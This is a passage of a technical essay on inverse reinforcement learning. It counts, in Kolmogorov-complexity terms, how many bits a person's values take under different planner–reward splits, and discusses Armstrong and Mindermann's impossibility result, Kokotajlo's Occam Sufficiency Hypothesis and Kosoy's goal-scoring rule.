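Another proposal is to limit the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. Limiting the reward function still allows the zero reward, which is about as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting the planner still allows the greedy planner, which takes 44 characters to write.

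Requiring the two halves to be of similar size excludes all three degenerate splits. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that someone can spread the information over both halves. For example, on odd-numbered days the planner could return π regardless of the reward, and the reward function could be zero. On even-numbered days the planner could act greedily, and the reward function could be R_π. Together they produce her exact policy every day, and each half describes part of it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this may not be the simplest split with similar halves, but see no reason to think that a sensible one would be simpler. This is not a proof, but a short program can build the odd-and-even split from π, so the intended split could be shorter by a few hundred bits at most. They also remark that most such suggestions they have heard come from a wish to avoid the result and not from a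 principled view of planners and rewards.

A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed testing reward functions against obvious examples. The commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when stabbing oneself was also possible. By this test, that one choice rules out any reward function that favors the stabbing or is indifferent between the two. This would exclude the zero reward and the reversed ones, but not R_π, because the policy makes the sandwich. Armstrong agreed that excluding a few reward functions is easy. But many others simpler than the intended one would remain, and excluding all of them would amount to writing the intended reward function by hand.

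The commenter has a point that easy tests could remove a large share of the bad candidates. But the test relies on the normative assumption that people don't want to stab themselves, not on a preference for short descriptions.

### When a tie matters

Physics has ties of this kind too, but they don't matter for prediction. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines tiny invisible angels that push every particle exactly as the equations of general relativity require. No experiment could favor Einstein's theory over the angel theory, because the two make the same predictions. Occam's razor favors Einstein's theory, but a physicist who used the angel theory would predict just as well.

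All splits of one policy also give the same predictions. The choice of split matters when somebody builds an AI to maximize its reward function. A shopping assistant that maximizes R_π will buy her chocolate at the till but not online, repeating any mistake she makes. One that maximizes −R_π will do the opposite in both places. Under the zero reward, all actions score equally, including harmful ones.

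A reader's comment under Armstrong's piece gives a less artificial example. An AI might conclude that a person who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to, and drinks it because of some limitation. It might similarly conclude that people want heroin, because they would act as if they did after trying it, and that they are mistaken not to try it. With a suitable model of human error, each theory can fit everything people do.

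Simplicity priors have failed in a similar way for agents that act on them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions using a simplicity prior over all computable environments. They note that changing the programming language changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, but AIXI's choice of actions has no such guarantee. They construct a prior that gives high probability to a world where any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects the policy to earn a reward that isn't close to zero, it follows the policy and never learns that the penalty doesn't exist. Extra exploration can help, because a single forbidden action would show whether the penalty was real. No experiment on the shopper could distinguish two splits of her full policy in this way.

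## Counting the bits under different splits

Splits with the same total length can divide it very differently between the planner and the reward function. The value bit count can therefore differ greatly between them, because it is the length of the reward function alone. *humans have no values*, the original version of Armstrong's post, mentions in passing that complexity can shift between the planner and the reward function without raising the total. Neither that post nor the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann quantifies the shift. The figures below are a new calculation from the paper's definitions.

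### A policy with no pattern

An agent can be in any of 1,000 states and has four possible actions in each, so its policy is a list of 1,000 choices. Each choice takes two bits to record, so the list takes 2,000. If the choices have no pattern, as if each had been drawn at random, no program much shorter than the list can output it, and K(π) is about 2,000 bits.

Nearly all of this agent's 4^1,000 possible policies are like that, since few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. K(π) can't be much higher than 2,000 bits either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an upper limit of the string's length plus twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. Here the logarithmic term is 22 bits.

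"About" also covers fixed overheads, such as the 352 bits that the greedy planner takes in Python. They don't grow with the policy, so they would be negligible for an agent with a million states. The figures below exclude them, with the description of the environment taken as given.

| Split | Planner bits | Reward bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward; the planner stores the policy | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
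| Reward for following the policy; greedy planner | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The negative of that reward; anti-greedy planner | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mixed: the reward covers states 1 to 500, and the planner stores the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Unrelated random reward; the planner stores the policy | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The first three rows are the degenerate splits. The mixed split works like the odd-and-even-days example, but it divides states instead of days, so each half stores 500 choices.

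In the last row, a separate coin toss sets the reward for each of the 4,000 state-action pairs, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The indifferent planner ignores these rewards and returns the stored policy.

All five splits produce the same 1,000 choices, but this agent's values take 0, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 bits, depending on the split.

### How far the count can move

The switch can come at any state, not just state 500. If the reward function covers the first k states, it takes 2k bits, the planner takes 2,000 − 2k, and recording k takes about ten more. The reward function takes 100 bits when k = 50 and 1,900 when k = 950.

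Policies that do have a pattern give the same kind of range. Take any split whose total, K(p, R), is within c bits of the shortest possible. Then, ignoring fixed overheads:

- **The total is close to K(π).** It can't be much less, since every split produces the policy, and the zero-reward split shows that the shortest total can't be much more.
- **The reward function takes at most about K(π) + c bits.** A program that outputs both halves becomes a program for R once somebody adds an instruction to discard the planner.
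- **The reward function can take almost no bits.** The zero reward does.
- **It can take any number in between.** Cut the shortest program for π in two. Let the reward function contain the first k bits, written as 0s and 1s in its first k entries, and let the planner contain the rest. The planner joins the two pieces and runs the result.

The reward function in the last step takes about k bits. The first piece can't be compressed much further, because that would also shorten the whole program, which is already the shortest. Nobody would accept this as an account of what a person wants, but it counts as a split because p(R) = π.

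So among near-shortest splits, the total stays near K(π), while the reward function's share can range from almost none to almost all of it.

Among near-shortest splits, when one half takes fewer bits, the other takes more. By a chain rule that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists among the standard properties of K, the total K(p, R) equals K(R) plus the bits needed to describe the planner once R and K(R) are known. In a near-shortest split the total is close to K(π), so the planner adds about K(π) − K(R) bits.

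This is also why the total has to be the length of one program for both halves, not the sum of two separate lengths. The indifferent planner p_π and the reward for following the policy, R_π, each take 2,000 bits to describe separately, so their lengths sum to 4,000. But one program can store the policy once and build both halves from it, so the total is about 2,000. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that which length we use hardly matters for their degenerate splits, because one half of each is trivial. It matters for pairs like this one, whose halves share information.

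Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as an "absolute and objective" measure of the information in it. That description fits each row in the table, up to the choice of programming language. The reward bits differ between rows because each row has a different reward function.

Without a preference for short splits, the reward function can take even more than K(π) bits. The last row's reward function is twice as long as the policy, and it could be much longer. If each of the 4,000 rewards were a random number with 20 binary digits, the reward function would take 80,000 bits, and the indifferent planner would still produce the same policy.

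Simplicity therefore rules out the 80,000-bit reward function and limits the count to about K(π), but it doesn't raise the lower limit above zero. Unless the intended split is close to the shortest, the upper limit doesn't apply to the reward function people would accept.

### An agent with simple values and a biased planner

The patternless agent may seem an unfair test. Nobody would say that an agent acting at random has values, so it isn't surprising that we can't tell from its behavior how many bits they take.

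Another agent has the same 1,000 states and four actions, but its behavior comes from a simple goal and an imperfect way of pursuing it. The agent might plan several steps ahead but give in to whatever is within reach, as the shopper may do at the till. Its intended reward function takes 100 bits, and its biased planner takes 300. If this pair is the shortest description of the policy, K(π) is about 400 bits, although a plain list of the choices would still take 2,000.

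That assumption is as favorable to simplicity as it could be, and whether it holds for people is a separate question. Even so, the same constructions give these figures:

| Split | Planner bits | Reward bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Intended, with both halves reversed | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Zero reward; the planner stores the policy | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Reward for following the policy; greedy planner | 0 | 400 | 400 |
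| The negative of that reward; anti-greedy planner | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| The reward holds half of the policy's shortest program | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The count still ranges from 0 to 400. (With such small totals, the overheads would swamp everything in Python. Multiplying every figure by a thousand fixes that and leaves the proportions unchanged.)

The policy is now stored as a 400-bit program instead of a list of choices. The program contains the intended reward function, which takes 100 bits and describes what the agent wants, and the intended planner, which takes 300 bits and includes the agent's errors. The zero-reward split counts all 400 bits as planner bits, so the reward count is 0 and everything the agent wants is treated as habit. If the reward is for following the policy, the reward count is 400, which treats every mistake as something the agent wants.

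Using only the shortest split makes the count depend on the programming language. That split gives 100 bits by assumption, but it is shorter than the others by no more than the overheads. A different language could make the zero-reward split the shortest, and this small change in total length would reduce the reward function's share from 100 bits to 0.

Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, wrote that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted by Rawat and Rust). In chess, for example, the reward is just 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The example partly supports this common expectation, since the intended reward function in the table is a quarter of the length of the policy. But it describes the behavior only to someone who already has the planner, and other splits of the same policy have reward functions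 as long as the policy itself.

The intended reward function could also be simple even if people are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann have a section on "the high complexity of the genuine human reward function", but its arguments are about the planner and reward function together. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that such a pair could combine a complex planner with a relatively simple reward function, which seems right. If psychologists discovered another thousand biases, K(p*, R*) would go up, but K(R*) might not change.

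### Taking the minimum over equivalent rewards

Even after choosing a split, we can write the same preferences in many ways. Rescaling and shaping can make a reward function longer to describe without changing which plans are best, so we have to leave the extra bits out of the count.

If we shape the 100-bit reward function from the last example with an h that assigns a random ten-bit number to each of the 1,000 states, the result takes about 10,000 bits. The extra bits carry no information about what the agent wants, but the shaped function does contain them, because anyone who knows the original can recover h by comparing the two functions on steps that end in the state where they began. With a discount of 0.9, the shaped reward on such a step equals the original reward minus 0.1 times h.

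Shaped rewards also arise without anyone designing them. Rawat and Rust note that if an agent's choices are noisy in the way economists usually assume, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. This function is the true reward shaped by the value the agent expects from each state, so measuring it as it stands would count the results of the agent's planning along with its preferences.

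The obvious remedy is to take the shortest reward function in the equivalent set. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do something very similar to make learned reward functions easier for people to read. They search all the shaped versions of a reward function for the one whose rewards are sparsest or smoothest. In one test, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid gets 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Random shaping turns these rewards into a confusing pattern of numbers, and the search recovers something close to the original.

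If we replace their cost with K, the count becomes

K_min(R) = the smallest K(R′) among all R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where λ is any positive number, h is any function of states and β is the discount. This is the definition of equivalent rewards in Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They show that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. They also cite a result that the set can't safely include other additive changes. Any addition that isn't shaping will, for some reward function and some environment, leave no optimal policy in common with the original.

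The reward here depends on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and action. In the earlier example, the shopper's choice changed because the bonus of 9 for taking the aisle to the sweets till remained even after that aisle led to the plain till instead. If the bonus depends on where she ends up, it falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0 once the aisle leads to the plain till, and she still prefers the plain aisle, by 1 to 0.

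Nobody can compute K_min exactly, because nobody can compute K. But there is a shortcut that comes close. Gleave and colleagues define a standard version of each reward function, called its canonical form. For a step from s to s′, with averages taken over fixed distributions of states and actions, they make three changes to the reward:

- subtract the average reward for leaving s;
- add β times the average reward for leaving s′;
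- subtract β times the average reward overall.

The shaping cancels because raising h(s), for instance, lowers both the reward for the step and the average for leaving s by the same amount. In general, two reward functions have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping (*STARC*, 2023). Dividing by the largest absolute value also removes the scale.

A fixed program turns every member of an equivalent set, including the shortest, into the same canonical form. So the canonical form is longer than the minimum by at most the length of that program. It can't be shorter, because it also belongs to the set. Anyone with a reward function can compute its canonical form and compress it to get an upper bound on the count.

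Taking the minimum doesn't narrow the range in the first table. Apart from the two constant ones, no two reward functions that assign only 0s and 1s to states and actions are equivalent. Shaping that keeps rewards independent of the next state can only shift them all by the same amount, and no combination of a shift and a positive rescaling turns one mixture of 0s and 1s into another. A short program could therefore recover the original from any equivalent reward function, however it was shaped, by trying all the 0-and-1 functions until it found the match. No equivalent can be much shorter than the original, so the counts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hold, and the zero reward still takes almost no bits.

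The minimum also doesn't remove errors in a reward function learned from data. When Jenner and Gleave applied their method to rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviors, the results were often simpler but still noisy. They conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, since the method had recovered clean rewards from shaped versions of the true one. The compressed size of a learned reward function therefore includes the bits that encode its errors.

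The last choice is how many situations the count should cover. If the environment will never change, Jenner and Gleave also let reward move between an action's possible next states, as long as the average stays the same. This larger set of equivalent reward functions can only lower the minimum, but it may include functions that would recommend different actions after the environment changes. The narrower set seems safer for human values, since people hope those values will guide AI systems in new situations.

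An equivalent reward function may also need a different planner. The greedy planner looks only at the current step, so reward shaping can change its choice even when the ranking of long-term plans stays the same. The minimum therefore depends on the preferences, not on which version of the reward function a particular planner uses.

### The same count for opposite values

Suppose somebody settles on a split, takes the minimum and somehow learns the exact count. They still wouldn't know what the agent wants.

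Given a program for R, eighteen more characters of Python produce its negative:

`lambda s,a:-R(s,a)`

So K(R) and K(−R) differ by at most about 144 bits, and by much less in a language with a shorter way to flip a sign. This bound applies to the reward function alone, whatever the planner is, while Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed splits applies to the combined length of the planner and reward function. The bound also holds for the minimum over equivalent reward functions, because reversing every function equivalent to R gives the set of functions equivalent to −R.

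R and −R are as far apart as possible by any measure that depends on content. Gleave and colleagues define a distance between reward functions as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the functions' canonical forms. This distance ranges from 0 to 1. The canonical form of −R is the negative of R's, so ρ is −1 and the distance is 1, unless R is equivalent to the zero reward.

Less extreme differences can also leave the bit count nearly unchanged. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. Swapping the labels B and C turns one ranking into the other, so their descriptions have nearly the same length. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the user's least favorite.

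In the patternless example, knowing the bit count barely helps identify the reward function. Each of the 4^1,000 possible policies has its own reward function R_π, and more than 99.9% of these functions have a count within about ten bits of 2,000, apart from the overheads. The number 2,000 takes only 11 bits to write, so learning it can supply little more than 11 of the 2,000 bits needed.

Grünwald and Vitányi draw a related distinction between the complexity of a message and the information gained by receiving it. A source that can send only two messages conveys at most one bit on average, even if both messages are extremely complex. If we had somehow narrowed the shopper's values down to R or −R, knowing the length of R wouldn't help us choose between them, but we would need only one more bit to do so, whether R took 100 bits or two million.

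## How much extra information the intended split needs

An observer who can predict everything the shopper would ever do still has to learn which parts of her behavior reflect her preferences. The amount of extra information this takes limits how many more bits her values can need than her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann think the intended split needs a lot of extra information. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, objected that they hadn't shown this, and Armstrong answered him at length.

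### A limit on the count

Take the shortest program that outputs her policy π, and the shortest program that outputs her intended reward function R* when given π. Run the first and pass its output to the second. Together they output R*, so

K(R*) ≤ K(π) + K(R*|π) + a constant.

The constant covers the instructions that connect the two programs. It doesn't grow with the programs' length, because *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) defines K using programs that mark their own end.

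K(R*|π) is the information needed, given π, to specify which features of her behavior are preferences. For other reward functions, it can be small or large. The reward for following the policy takes 19 characters of Python, or 152 bits, given π, however complicated π is. The random reward function for the patternless agent takes 4,000 bits even given π, because the coin tosses were independent of the policy.

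The limit can be far above the true count. The chain rule, which Grünwald and Vitányi state for any two objects, allows a closer figure. Applying it to π and R* in both orders gives, up to logarithmic terms,

K(R*) ≈ K(π) + K(R*|π) − K(π|R*).

The last term is the number of bits needed to predict her once we know what she wants, so most of those bits describe her errors and habits. In the earlier example with simple values, the policy took 400 bits, 300 of them for the planner. If K(R*|π) is close to zero there, the count is 400 + 0 − 300 = 100 bits, although the limit alone would allow 400.

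### Why the extra information might be large

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended split is not among the simplest compatible splits (Conjecture 9). They call the conjecture informal and give three reasons for it instead of a proof. Propositions 7 and 8 don't depend on it.

One reason is that the intended split also specifies a detailed *bias function*, which gives, for each situation, how far her behavior falls short of the best available under R*. The paper's example is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just heard. Her policy includes both anchoring and paying more for better-tasting chocolate without labeling either, while the intended split counts only anchoring as a bias.

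Armstrong works through a small case in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. A person bids for chocolate in an auction that rewards honest bids. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 and describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The person bids as follows:

| Number mentioned | Milk ("sweet") | Dark ("sour") |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
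| 0 | €30 | €20 |

Hearing the number moves every bid by €10. This could be anchoring bias, or the bidder could get €10 worth of enjoyment from naming a price close to a number just heard. Milk chocolate also gets €10 more than dark, which has three possible explanations. The bidder may prefer milk. Or the bidder may prefer dark by €10 but be biased by the words, with the pleasant word adding €10 to the milk bid and the unpleasant word taking €10 off the dark bid. Or the words may change how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate, in which case their effect is part of the reward. Two explanations of the first effect and three of the second make six splits, and choosing among them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

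An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. A rational bidder who enjoys matching it would choose 0 and pay less. A bidder who knows about the anchoring bias might name the price they would have bid anyway, so that the number has no effect. But that choice would also fit a rational bidder who gets a further reward from naming a true valuation when asked. Armstrong grants that this explanation looks contrived, but he argues that this is only because we already assume a good deal about people, such as that they want money and are fairly efficient at getting it, and that an AI would not have those assumptions unless somebody supplied them.

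We can't use the toy case to estimate how large K(R*|π) is for a real person, because it comes with a list of six candidates. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases. If 300 features of behavior each needed one yes-or-no answer, the answers would take 300 bits. We would also have to specify where each feature is in the policy, and if that took 1,000 bits per feature, the total would be about 300,000 bits. Nobody has measured the number of features or how many bits it takes to locate each one.

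An earlier draft of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, turns the bias argument into a conditional theorem. Let b be the bias function and C a constant large enough to cover a few simple operations. Suppose b adds more than 5C bits to the description of the policy π. The intended split yields both π and b, so it takes at least K(π, b) − C bits, which is more than K(π) + 4C. The three degenerate splits each take at most K(π) + 4C bits, so they are all shorter than the intended one. If C were 600 bits, like the rough Python figure for c, b would have to add more than 3,000 bits.

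The argument depends on that supposition. A NeurIPS reviewer told Armstrong and Mindermann that it was a strong assumption and the draft didn't justify it. The reviewer found the explanation in their response convincing and raised the paper's score.

Their other two reasons are less direct. Judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and within one person, which would be surprising if they followed from a short formula. And nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

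Variation in judgments between people and over time seems to me weak evidence about how many bits the intended split needs. Choosing one of eight billion people as the judge takes 33 bits, and choosing one second of an 80-year life takes another 31. Writing out the chosen judgments might take far more, but that would be true even if everyone agreed. Variation is a better reason to doubt that a single intended split exists. In their earlier draft, Armstrong and Mindermann also stress the opposite, that people often agree about which behavior is irrational.

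### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate splits are nearly the shortest, but he proposes that the intended split may be the shortest of all. He calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward function. The degenerate splits must contain that program plus a little extra code, so a search from shortest to longest would reach the intended split first. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that the three reasons don't count against it.

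People are complicated, so even the shortest program that reproduces their behavior will be long. The intended split is also complicated, but that doesn't show that anything shorter would produce the same behavior.

A program doesn't have to be longer to contain more information. For example, the first million decimal digits of √2 don't logically determine the next digit. A very short program that computes √2 and stops after a million digits does determine it, since we can remove the instruction to stop. Similarly, a planner and a reward function might determine things that the policy doesn't and still be the shortest way to produce the policy.

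Kokotajlo also argues that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Let L be the laws of nature and C the initial conditions, so that L(C) = E, the whole history of events. Physics has degenerate splits too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that produces E, or they could be E itself, with a law that does nothing. Neither split needs to be much longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated and contain more information than E, and physicists have not finished finding them. If these facts showed that the true split was much longer than the shortest one, physicists could not use simplicity to find the laws of nature either, and few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on such grounds.

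Everyday judgments give him some support. Suppose somebody professes concern for the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective charities. Many people would conclude that this person wants to look concerned. Simplicity seems to be part of the reason, since the alternative is to say that the person wants to help and add a separate excuse for each failure. But both explanations take for granted much of what we know about human error, so the example doesn't test whether simplicity would favor either of them over a degenerate split.

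### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong's main answer compares the splits to zipped files, each compressed as far as possible. One file unzips to an image that stands for the policy, and perhaps a small blank image. A second file unzips to the same policy image and a large, detailed image that stands for the bias function. If the detailed image is at least partly independent of the policy image, the second file has to be larger. The blank image stands for the bias functions of the degenerate splits, which have the same value everywhere (0 for the indifferent and greedy planners, and −1 for the anti-greedy one).

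The conclusion follows if the images are independent, but Kokotajlo replied that independence is the point in dispute. Suppose the first image takes a million bits and the detailed one takes 200,000 on its own. The second file takes 1.2 million bits if the images are independent, but only about a million if the shortest program for the first image computes the detailed one along the way.

Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get the bias function from the policy, but he took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence that there isn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "simple" here means short to describe, and philosophers and economists would not have found a short method useful if nobody could run it. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, one such method is to find the shortest program for π and read the reward function out of it. Grünwald and Vitányi show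 that an object and the length K of its shortest program are enough to find such a program, by running all programs of that length in parallel until one outputs the object. For a policy of a million bits, specifying K takes 20 to 40 bits, and marking where R* sits in the program takes a few dozen more. So K(R*|π) could be around a hundred bits, plus the fixed code for the search, even though nobody could ever run the search.

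Armstrong said that two bits are enough to exclude all three degenerate splits. He added that other splits, almost as degenerate, would still fit the new information, and that excluding those too would eventually mean defining the intended split by hand. That is right if many other splits are shorter than the intended one. If Kokotajlo is right, none are, and two bits might be nearly all we need.

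His answer on physics resembles his point about the angel theory, which was that prediction doesn't require the division. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened if, say, somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the answer is that posting the codes would have been harmless. One commenter suggested giving a predictor a record in which somebody posts the codes and having it predict what comes next, which doesn't require dividing physics into laws and initial conditions.

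Another commenter pointed out a difference that I find more convincing. A law of physics applies again and again within one history, so the history contains many of its inputs and outputs. A person's planner works on only one reward function, and nobody observes that function or sees what the planner would do with another. Physicists therefore have evidence about their division that an observer of the shopper lacks. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that the intended split is long, so Kokotajlo's criticism of the three reasons still stands.

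### What log₂(n) measures

In a footnote to the exchange, Armstrong suggests a way to measure the missing information. Let B be the shortest program that generates both the policy and the bias function, and let n be the number of programs no longer than B that generate the policy. Getting B from the policy then takes log₂(n) more bits, by his account. If B is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy, few extra bits are needed.

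This is correct, but it turns out to be the difference in length under another name. Let L be the length of B. A program of length L or less has a probability of at least 2^−L of coming up if we write programs by tossing coins. If n programs produce π, coin tossing produces π with a probability of at least n × 2^−L, and any object that likely has a short program. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the result as a lemma, which implies that log₂(n) is at most L − K(π), plus a logarithmic term. In the other direction, Gács proves that the logarithm of the number of programs of length exactly L that output π is L − K(π, L), up to a constant. Supplying L along with π adds at most about 2 log₂ L bits to K(π). So

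log₂(n) ≈ L − K(π), up to logarithmic terms.

If we count programs up to the length of the shortest one for the intended split, instead of up to B, log₂(n) is about K(p*, R*) − K(π). Suppose K(π) is 1,000,000 bits and K(p*, R*) is 1,003,000. Then log₂(n) is about 3,000, within roughly 40 plus a constant. We can't learn by counting programs whether the difference is 3,000 bits or 3, because we would have to know the difference to know n.

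A large n also doesn't mean that there are many rival accounts of the person, because Gács's proof builds the programs it needs by adding arbitrary unused bits to a shorter program that already works. Another comment in the exchange was that if N splits have similar lengths, the intended one has only about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that choosing by simplicity isn't random, and that many rivals are modified versions of a shorter theory. The padded programs are rivals of this kind, but excluding them doesn't show that the shortest remaining program is the intended split.

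### Where the missing bits would be

The difference K(p*, R*) − K(π) covers both the planner and the reward function, whereas the value bit count covers only the reward function. By the chain rule, the difference is K(R*|π) plus the bits needed to describe the planner once π and R* are known, again up to logarithmic terms. The planner can require these extra bits because it specifies what the shopper would do with any reward function, including ones she doesn't have. Conjecture 9 could therefore be true because the planner takes many bits to describe, even if her values are simple.

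The bias function has no such extra content. Anyone who has π and R* can compute it by comparing what she does in each situation with the best available under R*. So

K(b|π) ≤ K(R*|π) + a constant ≤ K(R*) + a larger constant.

If the bias function b takes many bits to describe even once the policy is known, her values, R*, must take at least about that many bits. That would provide the lower limit that simplicity couldn't. But a long list of biases doesn't show that b takes many bits beyond the policy. If R* takes 100 bits, b takes at most about 100 bits more than the policy, whether she has three biases or three thousand. The argument from the bias function assumes that values are complicated, so it can't be used to show that they are.

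Three invented cases show how differently the bits can fall. All have a policy of 400 bits, and the figures leave out fixed overheads and logarithmic terms:

| Case | Whole split | Excess over the policy | Bits to get R* from the policy | Value bit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended split is the shortest | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The planner also covers reward functions she doesn't have | 1,400 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
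| She has preferences that never affect her behavior | 900 | 500 | 500 | 600 |

In the last case, her errors always keep 500 bits of her preferences from showing in anything she does or says. That seems unlikely for many of a real person's preferences, since a full policy includes the person's answers to every question anyone could ask. One commenter similarly argued that remarks people make, like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising", should help exclude degenerate splits. Armstrong replied that a remark is more behavior, and that somebody still has to assume it is true.

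The assumption needed to separate preferences from mistakes can't come from observation, but it could be short. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI which already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. Such an instruction fits in a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, so K(R*|π, D) may be small when D contains the research and the concepts. Whether K(R*|π) is also small depends on how much of D the policy already contains.

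A reader of the same piece doubted that preferences and biases contain more information than behavior, since behavior includes a lot of detail unrelated to either. An account that left out this detail could be shorter than the policy, but it would not be a split, because it would not satisfy p(R) = π.

### If people contain no reward function

Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires the shortest program for a person's behavior to contain the intended reward function. A commenter replied that it would be astonishing if people really had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximize and that drove their behavior. Armstrong also sees the split between preferences and mistakes as a way of viewing a person, useful for predicting behavior or learning which preferences to satisfy, rather than a natural fact about the world.

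This seems to me the best reason to doubt the hypothesis. The shortest program might describe a brain and how it learns, and its parts need not match what we call wanting or making mistakes. Kokotajlo himself expects the simplest account of a person to have many components, and expects philosophical debates about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. He also thinks simplicity is probably insufficient, partly because the shortest program might simulate another universe with simple laws, whose inhabitants write out the person's policy, and then output what they wrote.

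Even so, we can't tell how large K(R*|π) is just from the absence of a reward function. If the shortest program had 50 components and each was entirely preference or error, 50 bits would be enough to label them all. Separating preference from error could take far more bits if every component mixed the two.

### What each view implies for the count

If Kokotajlo is right, K(R*|π) is negligible for a large policy, so K(R*) is at most about K(π). K(R*) could be much lower, since most of the policy's bits may describe the planner. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, K(p*, R*) is well above K(π), but K(R*) is greater than K(π) only if the information in R* that is missing from the policy exceeds the information in the policy about her errors and habits. Neither view gives a number for K(R*), and an estimate of K(π) is a safe upper limit on it only if Kokotajlo is right.

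His hypothesis wouldn't make simplicity a reliable guide either, since a change of programming language could still make the reversed split the simplest. Kokotajlo objected that any theory has a doubly negated version of almost the same length, so the same argument would count against Occam's razor everywhere. But the doubly negated version does no harm in prediction, whereas an AI given the reversed split would act on −R*.

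Ruling out the reversed split therefore still takes one more bit, which has to come from an assumption about the shopper, such as that she usually does better than the worst she could do.

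## Fixing the split with a rule or a model of human error

Ruling out the reversed split leaves many others, so researchers have tried stronger assumptions about what goals look like or how people make mistakes. Most of these assumptions yield a reward function whose bits we could count. Two cases show how much the results differ: the shopper who buys chocolate at the till but not online, and the earlier agent with simple values, whose intended reward function takes 100 bits, its planner 300 and its policy 400.

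### Rules that look for a simple goal pursued well

Each degenerate split has either no goal or a goal as complicated as the behavior it explains. Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule that looks for something in between: a simple goal that the agent achieves to a degree that chance would rarely match. The rule gives a score to every utility function U, which here means a reward function added up over time:

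score(U) = difficulty of doing as well by U as the agent does − complexity of U.

The difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent. The longer that policy is, the less likely coin tosses are to produce it. The utility function with the highest score counts as the agent's goal. (Kosoy's full definition also subtracts the complexity of the agent's beliefs about the world, which we take as given here.)

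The rule would fail in a small world if it used plain Kolmogorov complexity. Once U is written down, "search for the policy that does best by U" is a short policy, so no difficulty could exceed the complexity of U by more than a fixed overhead. One of Kosoy's remedies is to add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Searching through all strings of n bits then adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. In chess, for example, a reward for winning takes few bits to specify, but a program that beats strong players has to store a lot of chess knowledge or do a lot of searching.

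Suppose that, with computation included, the simple agent's reward function still takes 100 bits and its policy 400, and that the simplest policy that scores as well on the intended reward takes 350. These invented figures leave out fixed overheads.

| Reward function | Difficulty of doing as well | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 350 | 100 | 250 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
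| Reward for following the policy | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The negative of the intended reward | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The rule picks the intended reward function by a margin that can grow with the size of the agent, while a change of programming language shifts each score by at most a constant. Under a simplicity prior, all these reward functions belonged to splits within a few hundred bits of each other, however large the agent. The rule also picks the goal over its negative, because an agent that does well by a goal does so badly by the negative that almost any policy would do at least as well by the negative as the agent does. The assumption that people do better than chance is therefore part of the rule.

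The rule doesn't help with the shopper's two choices. Her own policy always does as well as she does, so no score can exceed the roughly two bits needed to specify that policy. The rule is useful only with a long record of hard-won success.

It can also select a simple means to many ends instead of the ends themselves. Money helps with nearly everything, so a person who does well by her own values usually also does well by the goal of having money. If that goal takes 60 bits and the difficulty of matching her wealth is 330, the goal scores 330 − 60 = 270, which is higher than the score of her intended values. Increasing entropy is another candidate, since achieving almost anything on a large scale uses up energy.

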